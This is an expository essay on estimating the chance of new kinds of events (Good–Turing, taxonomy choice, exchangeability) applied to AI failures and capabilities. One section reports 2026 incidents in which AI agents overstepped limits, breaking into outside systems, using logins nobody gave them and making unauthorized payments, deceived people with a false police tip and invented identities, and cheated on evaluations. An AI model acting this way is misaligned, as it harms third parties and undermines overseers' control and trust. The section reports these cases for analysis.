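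Their other test checked whether high estimates went with wrong answers, since a model that gives many different answers to a question may be unable to answer it correctly. They did, and the estimates flagged errors about as well as the best competing methods. However, the second measure on its own did at least as well, although it makes no allowance for unseen meanings and can be lower than the number of meanings already observed. So success at flagging errors is not evidence that the estimates count unseen meanings correctly. The estimates would also fail to flag an error if a model gave the same wrong answer ten times. The models in these tests had at most 12 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

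### Facts that appear once in the training data

Kalai and colleagues' bound links a model's errors about birthdays to the singleton rate, which they measure in the training data rather than in the model's answers. The share of birthday facts that appear only once in training estimates how often a question will concern someone whose birthday never appeared there. The model can only guess among 365 dates for such a person, so nearly every guess is wrong. It could avoid the error by saying "I don't know", but a model that imitates its training data will not give that reply much more often than it appears in the data.

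The guaranteed error rate is somewhat lower than the singleton rate itself. With N training examples, the following holds with probability at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − δ.

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training data give to the answers the model rates above a certain threshold. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million. With 10,000 examples, it guarantees nothing.

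The bound also assumes that the facts are random, so that no pattern helps with an unfamiliar case, and that each question has one correct answer, with only one way to write it. The questions must come from the same distribution as in training. The proof also assumes that the training data has no errors, but this doesn't weaken the argument, since errors would presumably make the model worse.

Calibration is the assumption most likely to fail. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which always says "I don't know" makes no errors but is poorly calibrated, so its δ is large. They expect δ to be small just after the first stage of training, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its score. Later stages no longer push δ down. GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.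 The bound therefore applies to models fresh from the first stage, while most people use models that have also gone through the later ones.

The researchers proved this result and refer to later work by Miao and Kearns for an empirical study. KnowSum has no such proof at a factor of 100. But the result gives the frequency of a familiar kind of error on questions like those in training, and doesn't show whether the model will make unfamiliar kinds of error.

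### Could the method count discoveries?

KnowSum cannot detect a new theorem. If ChatGPT-4o had stated a correct theorem that no mathematician had ever thought of, the researchers would not have found it in their three reference works and would have discarded it along with the fabricated theorems. The estimates of unseen theorems therefore include only theorems that someone already knows.

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses systems that are meant to find things nobody knows. Such a system generates a batch of candidates, such as mathematical proofs, and a verifier accepts or rejects them. The system stores the accepted ones and trains on them before generating the next batch. *NOVA* proves that Good–Turing, applied to one batch, measures variety rather than the chance of a discovery, because it estimates how much of the current generator's output is missing from that batch.

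The chance that the next proof is new to the batch can differ greatly from the chance that it is a discovery. Suppose a batch of 1,000 proofs contains 300 that appear only once, so that f1/n is 30%. If the proofs missing from the batch are all invalid or already in the archive, none of them would be a discovery. Conversely, a batch that repeats one proof 1,000 times has no singletons, but that proof may be new to everyone. A better estimate of the chance of a discovery would be the share of the batch that is both valid and absent from the archive. This is an ordinary frequency, and estimating it depends more on a reliable verifier than on a theory of unseen species.

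The verifier has to become more reliable as discoveries become rarer. Suppose half of all candidates are invalid, and the verifier passes 1% of the invalid ones and 90% of the valid ones. When 10% of candidates are genuine discoveries, about 5% of the apparently new kinds accepted into the archive are mistakes, but that share rises to about 85% when only 0.1% of candidates are discoveries.

Avestimehr and colleagues also derive how many candidates the system must generate to make further discoveries. They assume that its exposure to the j-th-ranked valid result falls off like j^(−α), where α is greater than 1. (This α is a different quantity from Eriksson's.) The number of candidates needed for D discoveries then grows like D^α, so if α is 2, twice as many discoveries require four times as many candidates. This forecast of discovery depends on an assumed tail, as the power law for the log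 does. It also covers only results that the generator can reach. If retraining never expands that initial range, results outside it stay undiscovered however long the generator runs.

### Does the estimate apply to another model?

The best-supported credence in this section is about what ChatGPT-4o, or one of the other eight models, would produce if asked for theorems with the same prompt and settings, over perhaps three times as many answers as the researchers already had. Even small changes to the procedure can affect the results. In the KnowSum experiments, clearer instructions and a higher temperature (a setting that makes answers more random) raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total.

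Changing the model matters more. From 30,000 lists by Llama 3B, KnowSum estimated that the model would name 296 more theorems in its next three million lists. Llama 70B, a larger model from the same family, named 1,432 theorems in its own 30,000 lists. Llama 3B had named 1,035, so at least 397 of the larger model's theorems were new. This doesn't mean the estimate was wrong, because it covered only further lists by Llama 3B. ChatGPT-4o, however, named 166 fewer theorems than the earlier ChatGPT-3.5.

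## How much does the answer depend on what counts as one kind?

When researchers counted the theorems that language models could name, they used reference works to decide whether two answers were the same. No such reference exists for the ways an AI assistant can fail. Suppose two of the company's 200 reports describe refunds that the assistant had no authority to promise, one to a customer who asked for a refund and one to a customer who didn't. One employee might file these as one kind of failure and another might file them as two. Neither would be wrong, but the choice affects the estimated chance that report 201 will be of a new kind.

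### Finer kinds, higher estimates

One taxonomy is finer than another if the staff can get to it from the other by only splitting kinds. Splitting never removes a singleton, because a kind with one report can't be split, but it may create more singletons. For example, a kind with seven reports can become as many as seven singletons. The number of reports, n, stays the same, so the Good–Turing estimate f1/n never falls as a taxonomy gets finer.

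At one extreme, the staff file everything under "failure". That single kind has 200 reports, so there are no singletons and the estimate is 0, as it would be for any log with more than one report. At the other extreme, they decide that no two conversations are alike and give every report its own kind, which makes the estimate 1. Between these extremes, some taxonomy of the same 200 reports yields any multiple of 0.5% except 99.5%. (If 199 reports are alone in their kinds, the last one must be alone too.)

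| Taxonomy of the 200 reports | Kinds | Singletons | Good–Turing | θ rule, θ fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind for everything | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Each singleton merged into a kind seen seven times | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7% |
| The staff's own | 60 | 20 | 10% | 13% |
| Each kind seen twice split in two | 80 | 60 | 30% | 20% |
| Every report its own kind | 200 | 200 | 100% | 100% |

The θ rule moves less between the middle rows, but it has the same extremes.

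The 30% may seem contrived, since it comes from splitting exactly those kinds that produce the most new singletons. Dividing every kind into two equally common halves would be more even-handed. The 20 singletons would remain singletons. Each kind seen twice would have an even chance of becoming two singletons, which adds 20 on average. Each kind seen seven times would produce one singleton with probability 14/128, which adds about two more. The expected estimate is then about 21%, about twice the original.

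Confidence intervals do not account for this sort of disagreement. The approximate 95% interval that Chang and colleagues recommend runs from 2.4% to 17.6% for the staff's 60 kinds and from 22.4% to 37.6% for the 80 kinds, so the two intervals don't overlap. The distribution-free guarantee holds for every taxonomy that the staff fix before they read the reports, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

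### What coherence requires

If report 201 is of a new kind under the coarser taxonomy, it is also of a new kind under the finer one, because any report that matches a fine kind already seen also matches the coarse kind containing it. So a coherent person cannot give a new coarse kind a higher probability than a new fine kind.

The Good–Turing estimates satisfy this rule automatically. The 10% and 30% estimates are consistent because they are probabilities of different events. Their difference, 20%, is the estimated chance that report 201 will be an unfamiliar variety of a familiar failure.

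But the rule doesn't determine what the credences should be. Credences of 10% and 30% satisfy it, and so do 1% and 2%, or 60% and 95%. We also can't use it to work out which taxonomy someone has in mind when they ask whether "something unprecedented" will happen, and the question has no definite answer until they specify one.

θ has to change with the taxonomy, as the fitted value does, from 28.7 with 60 kinds to 48.9 with 80. De Morgan's rule keeps θ at 1 and gives 0.5% under every taxonomy in the table, because it uses only the number of reports. If someone applied it to both the 60 kinds and the 80 kinds, coherence would require them to give no probability to an unfamiliar variety of a familiar failure, since a new coarse kind and a new fine kind would be equally probable. But the log with 80 kinds already contains 20 reports that were exactly that when they arrived, one from each pair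 that the staff split.

### Sensor readings and prompt instructions

Pal and colleagues refined a taxonomy of 1,533 five-second recordings, taken from a public dataset, of two people wearing motion sensors. They began with 14 activities as the states. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor, in six bands, produced 44 states, and adding three levels of movement intensity produced 78. The refinement increased the estimated under-supported mass, which is the share of probability in states with too few examples. Splitting a state can only reduce the number of examples in each part, so the direction of this result was certain in advance and only the size of the increase was unknown.

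The 95% in the paper's summary doesn't come from these 78 states. The wearable-sensor figure comes from a different dataset, 1,674 recordings of 12 activities supplied by a commercial partner, which the researchers divided much more finely by tilt, intensity and speed of rotation. If the 12 activities were the states, less than 3% of the recordings could be in states with fewer than five examples, because at most 11 activities could have four recordings or fewer, or 44 recordings in total. Reaching 95% requires at least 397 states. The same recordings and threshold can therefore give less than 3% or 95%, depending on how the recordings are sorted into states.

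The hospital version covers 275 admissions, which the researchers sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. All but 14 fell under codes with fewer than five examples. That share, 94.9%, matches the one for the sensor readings, and Pal and colleagues treat the match as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning systems. The evidence seems weak, because they could choose how finely to divide the sensor readings, and a different choice would have changed the sensor share but not the hospital one.

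They also note that merging states gives a lower bound on the figure for the true, finer states. The bound is useful if there is a true set of states at which splitting should stop. But tilt and rotation vary continuously, so a researcher can keep dividing them until every recording has its own state, and the figure is then 100% for any dataset.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* makes a similar comparison for text. The researchers collected 180 short instructions that might improve a prompt for each of five tasks, and grouped the instructions by how many words they shared. When two instructions had to share at least half of their combined vocabulary to count as the same kind, nearly every instruction was its own kind and f1/n stayed near 1. When a quarter was enough, the estimated total number of kinds was limited, ranging from 191 for one task to about 550 for another. The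 researchers point out that grouping by shared words inflates f1 because it separates paraphrases that a reader would merge, so they treat their curves as upper bounds on novelty.

They conclude that whether the supply of instructions runs out depends on how finely the instructions are grouped, not on the task. That goes slightly too far, since the tasks still differ by a factor of almost three at the coarser setting. Comparing two sources under one fixed taxonomy can be informative even if neither number means much alone.

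Such comparisons can also reverse when the definition of a kind changes. Suppose a rival assistant's log of 200 reports has 10 singletons and 40 kinds seen twice, with the rest in common kinds. Its estimate is 5%, against 10% for the company's assistant. If both companies split every kind seen twice into two singletons, the rival's estimate rises to 45% and the company's to 30%. KnowSum reports a similar reversal, in which Qwen2.5 7B had a higher estimate than ChatGPT-3.5 under the narrow criterion of theorems but a lower one under the broad criterion of all mathematical results.

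### The agent incidents of 2026

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating computers, had gone beyond what anyone had authorized. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), published on 24 October, lists such cases but was not compiled to estimate novelty. If each affected outside organization or person counts as one case, the timeline contains 14, excluding an attempt on a Canadian website that investigators could not confidently attribute.

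The table sorts them by broad type and by detailed circumstances (the developer, the kind of target, and roughly what happened). A few details come from Big Technology's *Here's Everything OpenAI's Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking*.

| Developer | Detailed circumstances | Cases | Broad type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hundreds of agents left an isolated security test and broke into Hugging Face, an AI company | 1 | misused computer systems |
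| OpenAI | An agent reached non-public files on an Australian health statistics site | 1 | misused computer systems |
| OpenAI | Agents obtained US Census Bureau data with a login that nobody had given them | 1 | misused computer systems |
| OpenAI | Agents copied public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission in an unintended way | 1 | misused computer systems |
| OpenAI, according to outside researchers | Agents tried and failed to get into a US Education Department site | 1 | misused computer systems |
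| Anthropic | Models broke into outside organizations during security tests | 3 | misused computer systems |
| Anthropic | A model sent a false tip about a murder to a police website | 1 | deceived people |
| Anthropic | A model invented identities to put pressure on a person | 1 | deceived people |
| Meta | A model broke into a company during a security test | 1 | misused computer systems |
| Google | A model broke into two companies in the same way during security tests | 2 | misused computer systems |
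| Google | A model broke into a company in a different way during a security test | 1 | misused computer systems |

If the 14 cases are sorted by broad type, 12 are of one kind and two are of the other. Neither kind appears only once, so f1/n is 0/14, or 0%. If the cases are sorted by detailed circumstances, there are 11 kinds, nine of which appear only once, so f1/n is 9/14, or 64%.

Small changes in how cases are classified can change both estimates. The model that invented identities did so to get malware approved, so that case could reasonably go under misused computer systems. The false police tip would then be a singleton, and the broad estimate would rise to 7%. Adding the affected organization's name to the detailed descriptions would make every case its own kind and raise the detailed estimate to 100%.

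Sorting the cases by cause gives an estimate in between. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* distinguishes OpenAI's agents, which got around restrictions, from the other three companies' models, which had internet access because somebody had misconfigured a test. If all five OpenAI cases go under the first cause and seven of the others under the second, the two cases of deception remain. The police tip fits neither cause, because Anthropic had set that model to work on live web pages. The estimate is 7% or 14%, depending on how one classifies the invented identities.

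Whether a past event had a precedent also depends on the taxonomy. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". The attack had several precedents if incidents are classified by broad type, although none was public at the time. Google's model had broken into three companies in May, and an OpenAI agent had entered the Australian site in June. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic later found an incident from January in its own security tests. The attack was new only under a classification by detailed circumstances, since no other case on the list involved hundreds of agents working together.

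Three cases outside the timeline can also be sorted both ways. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that downloaded hospital data from a government website after the site had refused it access, a model that changed live systems while looking up public data, and a model that made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. All three are new by detailed circumstances, where the estimated chance of a new kind was 64% for each. By broad type, the hospital download and the changes to live systems are familiar, but the payment is harder to classify. The broad estimate of 0% did well if the payment counts as another misuse of a computer system, but not if it counts as theft, which would be a new type. Three cases are too few to test either figure, and someone who chooses the classification after seeing the case can make almost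 any forecast look right.

A taxonomy with a fixed number of kinds avoids some of this discretion but limits how much novelty it can show. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation organization METR, had 44 entries, each graded on how far the agent went beyond its scope and how much it hid, with four tiers on each scale. If each of the 16 possible combinations is a kind, at most 15 can be singletons among 44 incidents, so f1/n can't exceed 34%. Once all 16 have occurred, the chance of a new kind is zero by definition, however strange the next incident is.

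### What counts as one event?

The estimate also depends on n, the number of draws, and so on what the person keeping the log counts as one draw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one incident, although it involved several models and about 700 agents, and damaged OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. If each agent's participation were a separate draw of the same kind, the detailed sorting would have eight singletons among 713 draws, and the estimate would fall from 64% to about 1%.

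Big Technology mentions a less dramatic example. OpenAI disclosed 53 instances in which user-provided images ended up on image-hosting sites, behind unlisted links. If the 53 instances count as one draw, they add a singleton to the detailed sorting and the estimate becomes 10/15, or 67%. If they count as 53 draws of one kind, the estimate becomes 9/67, or 13%. Counting them separately is defensible because each instance may have affected a different user. If they share a cause, counting them once is also defensible and would fit better with the assumption that draws are independent.

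It can be unclear whether an event belongs in the log at all. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes a technology reviewer whose Meta Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. He had chosen a setting that always allowed such actions, but thought the agent would still ask him about offers. The agent was within its scope according to the setting but not according to his understanding of it. Including the sale as a new broad type would raise the broad estimate from 0% to 7%.

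The timeline also omits failures in ordinary use, such as the deletions described in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary of reports by several developers. Counting the deletions as one event of a new type would again give a broad estimate of 7%. Counting each developer's loss as a separate event would leave the estimate at 0%, because the new type would then contain several events and not be a singleton.

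Leaving out repetitive events has the opposite effect from counting every agent. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations to be cheating, but its catalogue includes only the 18 incidents from those evaluations that it considered most interesting. The omitted cases were probably mostly repeats of familiar kinds. Omitting them lowers n much more than f1, so an estimate from the catalogue would probably overstate the chance that the next case of cheating will be of a new kind.

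## Is there a principled way to sort AI events into kinds?

The company's staff could settle their argument about the two refund reports if there were a single correct taxonomy. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason to doubt that evidence alone can identify it. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains it with an invented word. An object is "grue" if it is green and somebody has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If a thousand green emeralds are evidence that the next will be green, they seem to be equally good evidence that it will be grue, which for an emerald nobody has yet observed means blue.

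The same trick works on the log. Suppose that seven of the 200 reports concern unauthorized refunds and none concerns a forged signature. Call a report a "refund-swap" if it is among the first 200 and concerns a refund, or comes later and concerns a forged signature. Let a "forgery-swap" be the reverse. The log still has 60 kinds with the same counts, so f1/n is still 10%. But if report 201 concerns a refund, it now counts as a new kind, while a forged signature would count as an old one. The staff could pair each of the 20 kinds seen seven times with a different failure that has never occurred, and redefine them all this way. The estimate would stay at 10%, but if the old failures kept arriving at about the old rate, the chance that the next report is of a "new" kind would be above 60%.

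These definitions look contrived because they mention the report's number. Someone who grew up using the swapped kinds could make the same complaint about ours, because in her terms a refund failure is a refund-swap up to report 200 and a forgery-swap afterwards. Exchangeability doesn't settle which definitions to use either. Except by coincidence, the reports can't be exchangeable under both sets, so anyone who judges them exchangeable has already chosen the kinds. We need a way to identify the predicates whose past instances are a guide to future ones, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* calls "projectible".

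Goodman objected that Carnap's inductive logic works only if someone chooses the right predicates for its language. The choice matters even among ordinary words. One of Carnap's rules agrees with Laplace's rule of succession, so its results depend on how many categories the language has. Suppose an assistant has given ten harmless answers. If the only categories are "harmless" and "harmful", the chance that the next answer is harmful is 1/12, or about 8%. If the language divides harmful answers into mild and severe ones, the chance is 2/13, or about 15%.

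Carnap considered and set aside a relation that Zabell gives as "belongs to the same species as". It doesn't solve this problem, because it presupposes that the forecaster can already tell whether two animals belong to one species. Kingman's theorem applies equally well to the relation "is the same swapped kind as".

Goodman himself thought we should trust the predicates with the longest record of use in successful predictions. Many philosophers find this too dependent on historical accident. It also helps little with AI, because people have been classifying the misbehaviour of AI agents for only a few years. In practice, the staff disagree about ordinary descriptions, none of which has much of a record, and nobody proposes swapped kinds.

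### Sorting by cause

One alternative to habit is to sort failures by the mechanism that produces them, as a doctor classifies infections by the organism instead of the rash. If the assistant misreads dates because it assumes the American order, later reports of that fault will resemble the earlier ones, and one repair should stop them all. Sorting by mechanism rules out swapped kinds, because no single fault produces refunds up to report 200 and forgeries after it.

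But a failure can have causes at several levels. The assistant may have promised a refund because its instructions were vague, because training rewarded it for pleasing customers, or because nobody had to approve its promises. All three could be true, and sorting by each would group the incident with different reports.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) ran into this difficulty in *The AI Risk Repository* when they tried to classify published descriptions of AI risks. They started from a taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that separates internal from external causes. Their coders could not decide how far the "cause" of a risk extended, since it seemed to include intent and timing, so they dropped the category. Their final version records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it occurred before or after deployment,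 with an "other" option for each. None of the 27 possible combinations identifies a mechanism, so an assistant that accidentally leaks a password gets the same three labels as one that accidentally invents a refund policy.

Finding a cause also takes time. When report 201 arrives, the staff may not know for weeks whether it has the same cause as report 37. Still, engineers can sometimes trace a failure to a fault, repair the fault and check that the failure stops. In those cases, they can check the taxonomy against the causes without relying on anyone's opinion.

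### Sorting by response

Perhaps the company can sort its reports into kinds without knowing what the failures really are. It could count two reports as the same kind if the same procedure deals with both, and count a report as a new kind if no existing procedure can handle it. Suppose established procedures were enough for 16 of the 20 singletons, and each of the other four needed a procedure that the staff have used only once. The estimated chance that the next report will need a new procedure is then 4/200, or 2%. A lawyer and an engineer would group the reports differently without contradicting each other, because they need to prepare for different events.

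This makes the question definite, but past counts may still predict the answer poorly. Resetting a password is the right response whether the assistant leaked it through carelessness or because an attacker tricked it, so both leaks count as one kind. If attackers become more active next month, the combined count will be a poor forecast. The kinds also change with the company's tools. If the company buys software that can undo anything the assistant does, many kinds merge and their singletons disappear, even though the assistant behaves as before. That is acceptable in a measure of the company's readiness but misleading in a measure of the assistant's safety.

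### Fixing the rules in advance

The staff could also aim for an impartial taxonomy instead of the correct one. They would write the sorting rules before reading any reports, have two people apply them separately, and measure how often the two agree. Nobody could then choose the kinds to suit a conclusion, as anyone can with the agent incidents of 2026. But agreement does not make the kinds projectible, because two careful people could agree perfectly about swapped kinds. If the rules are a list, they also have no place for a failure that the list's writers did not foresee.

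The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues maintain, shows how such a list changes in practice. It contains 1,725 descriptions of risks from 74 documents. To sort them by type of harm, the researchers began with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models, which had six areas. They coded 100 descriptions, revised the categories to fit those that didn't belong, coded another 100, revised again, and then coded 577 more. The main addition was a seventh area for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, because many descriptions concerned technical failures that the original taxonomy did not cover. They also added a category for AI welfare and split another category in two because it mixed misaligned behavior with dangerous capabilities.

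This process produced 23 subdomains. The repository has since added about 950 more descriptions but only one more subdomain, multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. This apparently very low rate of novelty may partly reflect how broad the subdomains are, since "Lack of capability or robustness" could include many strange failures. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced "~200 new AI risk categories" by counting every entry taken from nine new documents, but the update added at most one subdomain.

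The repository doesn't provide the measure of agreement either. Only one person sorted each risk, with discussion where needed, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users can sort new risks reliably. Two reviewers did agree on 21 of 23 records, but that was in a practice round for choosing which documents to include. The categories also overlap, so the coders had to choose, for example, whether to put AI-generated disinformation under misinformation or malicious use.

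A more basic problem for forecasting is that the entries are descriptions of what might go wrong, not events. A risk that 50 authors mention isn't necessarily more frequent than one that two mention. Slattery and colleagues recommend the subdomains as a checklist for design reviews and audits, a use that doesn't depend on frequencies.

Even small sorting errors can noticeably raise a novelty estimate. Suppose an employee wrongly opens a new kind for 5% of the company's reports, chosen at random. Each of those reports becomes a singleton, and sometimes the report it should have joined becomes one too. The expected number of singletons rises from 20 to about 31, and the estimate from 10% to about 15%. Collecting more reports would not remove the error. Even if the assistant had no new kinds of failure left, the estimate would settle near 5%.

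### What microbiologists found

Biologists have criteria for species that don't depend on a statistician's convenience, such as which animals can breed with each other. Microbes are harder to classify, and researchers commonly sort them by their DNA, treating sequences at least 97% alike as one kind. Unlike the company, these researchers can check their sorting on a sample whose contents they know.

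Huse, Mark Welch and colleagues (2010), in *Ironing out the wrinkles in the rare biosphere through improved OTU clustering*, tested methods of grouping genetic sequences into kinds. They used about 216,000 sequences from a culture of the bacterium *E. coli*, grown from a single colony, that should have yielded two kinds. A common method produced 1,042 kinds, a second produced 277, and the researchers' own produced 88.

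Errors in reading the DNA explain part of the excess. Huse and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only sequences close enough to the originals to belong with them. The common method still found 129 kinds, because it puts a sequence in a group only if it is within 3% of every member. Their own method, which compares the sequences in pairs and requires only that the average distance be within 3%, found the correct number, two. In five natural samples, including sewage and seawater, their method found 22% to 34% fewer kinds than the common one, but nobody knows the correct number for those samples.

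Better grouping doesn't solve every problem with the threshold. In *E. coli* the extra kinds were mistakes. But *Divergence thresholds and divergent biodiversity estimates*, a study of zooplankton, found single species that yielded several kinds, and at least some of these seemed to reflect real variation within the species.

Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, tried to correct the number of singletons. In viral DNA from pig faeces, 8,025 of 9,988 sequences were singletons, which gives a Good–Turing estimate of 80%. Chiu and Chao assumed that the counts of kinds seen two, three and four times were reliable, and used them to estimate that there should have been 2,831 singletons. Using this number instead of the observed one lowers the Good–Turing estimate to 59%, and it lowered their estimate of the total number of kinds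 from 62,057 to 10,261. Two earlier methods gave totals of 1,990 and 846,113 for the same sample.

The correction can't be applied to the company's log, because the formula divides by the number of kinds seen three times, which is zero. Discarding every singleton, as some biologists do, makes f1/n zero whatever the true value is, though it is simpler. It also discards real organisms. In *Differences in Soil Fungal Communities*, 933 of 1,655 kinds of fungus were singletons, and 62% of those closely matched sequences already in a public database. According to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics*, one widely used program removes singletons and another keeps them.

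### Averaging over taxonomies

If no taxonomy is clearly best, a forecaster might average the results from several. Three of the taxonomies available to the staff gave 0%, 10% and 30%, which average 13%. But these are probabilities of three different events, so the average isn't the probability of any of them. The average also depends on which taxonomies the forecaster includes. Adding the one that makes every report its own kind raises it to 35%.

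Averaging does make sense when the uncertainty is about which taxonomy someone will use. Suppose the staff bet on whether report 201 will be "something new", and an outside judge is equally likely to apply the taxonomy with 60 kinds or the one with 80. The chance that the judge says yes is then 20%, the average of 10% and 30%. Forecasting competitions do ask people to predict verdicts like this, and 20% is a sensible credence about the verdict, but it doesn't settle which taxonomy the company should use.

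### When does a model have a new ability?

Capabilities are harder to sort than failures because an ability can come in degrees. The dispute over "emergent abilities" shows how much the sorting depends on measurement. In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that smaller language models lack and larger ones have. Scores on these abilities stay at chance until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above chance. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

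For example, suppose a model gets credit for a ten-step problem only if every step is right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A graph of the score would suggest a sudden new ability, even though p rose steadily.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports that, among nineteen models, those trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 operations scored almost nothing on a set of reasoning problems, while scores rose sharply above that level. The researchers fitted a trend to the weaker models' accuracy on each step and used it to predict the accuracy of the five strongest. The predictions held for every intermediate step but failed on the last, which in one set of problems was simple division. Since division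 is hardly an emergent ability, the researchers suspect that errors had accumulated across the steps.

Other work suggests that some jumps are real. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that abilities appear when a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain threshold, and that smoother scoring does not remove this threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same time, though only in small models.

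*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) disagrees with both camps. Models trained on the same data with the same settings can show a jump or a smooth trend depending on the random numbers used to start training. At a given size, only some training runs learn the skill, and the proportion that do can change gradually as models get larger. The evidence comes from toy models and partly retrained language models, because repeating full training runs is too expensive. If the result holds more widely, whether a model of a given size has an ability depends partly on chance, so one model per size is a poor sample.

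*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of these abilities as still contested. Whichever side is right, a novelty-sampling model would have trouble with capabilities, because it needs a yes or no for every draw. In the ten-step example, a pass mark of 10% requires p to reach 0.79 and one of 50% requires 0.93, so two evaluators could name different models as the first with the ability. Even if the jump is real, someone has to decide whether adding three-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones are one ability or two.

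An evaluator can avoid these choices by fixing a list of tasks and pass marks in advance, preferably basing each pass mark on how many errors a user could tolerate. Which tasks a model has passed is then a matter of fact. But the list leaves out any ability that nobody thought to test, which is the kind of novelty a species-sampling model was supposed to cover.

### Kinds that are good enough

Theorems that a model can name are the most defensible kinds, because mathematicians had sorted them before anyone sampled the model. We can use them to estimate how much of a known repertoire has yet to appear. Software faults are nearly as good when engineers can confirm a diagnosis by repairing the fault, and counting them can help a company decide whether to keep testing. Sorting events by the response they call for can help people decide how many unfamiliar problems to prepare for, as long as the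 result isn't presented as a measure of the system's safety. None of the proposals yields kinds for "unprecedented capabilities" or "new catastrophes" in general, because what counts as an ability depends on the chosen test, and a catastrophe can have many causes and call for many responses.

The company could also borrow the microbiologists' check by planting 30 known faults in a test copy of its assistant, collecting the resulting failures, and asking staff who don't know the number to sort them. If they report 90 kinds, many of the singletons in the real log are probably false too. If they report 30, the company has some reason to trust their sorting, at least for faults like those it thought to plant.

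## Does AI progress look like draws from an unchanging source?

Even if the staff pass the test with planted faults, so that their 60 kinds are sound, their 10% estimate still depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the reports must not matter. That assumption is doubtful for an assistant that its maker keeps updating, and even more doubtful for the AI industry as a whole. But anyone with a dated log can check one consequence of exchangeability.

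### The expected chance of a new kind cannot rise

Before any reports arrive, anyone who accepts exchangeability must think report 201 no more likely than report 101 to be of a new kind. To be of a new kind, report 201 must differ in kind from all 200 earlier reports. Exchangeability makes order irrelevant, so the chance that report 201 differs from reports 101 to 200 equals the chance that report 101 differs from reports 1 to 100, which is the chance that report 101 is of a new kind. Report 201 must also differ from reports 1 to 100, and this extra condition cannot raise its chance.

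The chance doesn't have to fall, however. It stays level if every report gets one of the one-off shades in Kingman's paintbox.

The result applies to forecasts made before seeing any reports. Later forecasts can rise as the staff learn about the source. Suppose they think the assistant either has a single recurring fault or never fails the same way twice, and that the two are equally likely. The first report is certain to be of a new kind, and the second has a 50% chance of being new. If the second is new, it rules out the single fault and the chance for the third rises to 100%, but if it repeats the first, the chance falls to 0%. Averaged over both cases, the chance for the third is still 50%, so the result holds. A rise in f1/n or in the fitted θ is therefore not enough to show that the source has changed.

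### Shuffling the log

The staff can test exchangeability by counting how many kinds first appeared in each half of the log. If the reports are exchangeable, all orderings of the 200 are equally probable, so a kind reported once is equally likely to appear in either half. A kind reported twice first appears in the second half only if both reports fall there, which has a probability of 100/200 × 99/199, or about 25%.

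| Reports of the kind | Number of kinds | Chance of appearing in the first 100 reports | Kinds expected in the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 75% | 15.0 |
| 7 | 20 | 99% | 19.9 |

About 45 of the 60 kinds should therefore first appear in the first 100 reports and about 15 in the second 100. Suppose the dates show a split of 24 and 36. In random arrangements, the number of kinds that first appear in the second half has a standard deviation of about 2.6, so 36 is about eight standard deviations above the expected 15. Fewer than one random arrangement in a billion would have so many, so the staff should conclude that the order matters.

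With this split, the forecasts could have been badly wrong. The first 100 reports might contain no singletons, only repeated reports of 24 kinds. Good–Turing would then have put the chance of a new kind at 0%. The fitted θ rule would have put it at about 9% and predicted about six new kinds in the next 100 reports, but there would have been 36. After all 200 reports, the two rules give their usual 10% and 13% because neither uses the dates, even though 36% of the last 100 reports were of new kinds.

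In the general version of the test, the staff choose a measure in advance, such as the average position at which kinds first appear, so they don't have to split the log in half. They calculate the measure for the real order, then a computer shuffles the reports 9,999 times and recalculates it each time. If 40 of the shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is 41/10,000, or about 0.4%. The test doesn't require a value of θ or any assumption about how common each kind is, because shuffling changes the order of the reports but not the counts.

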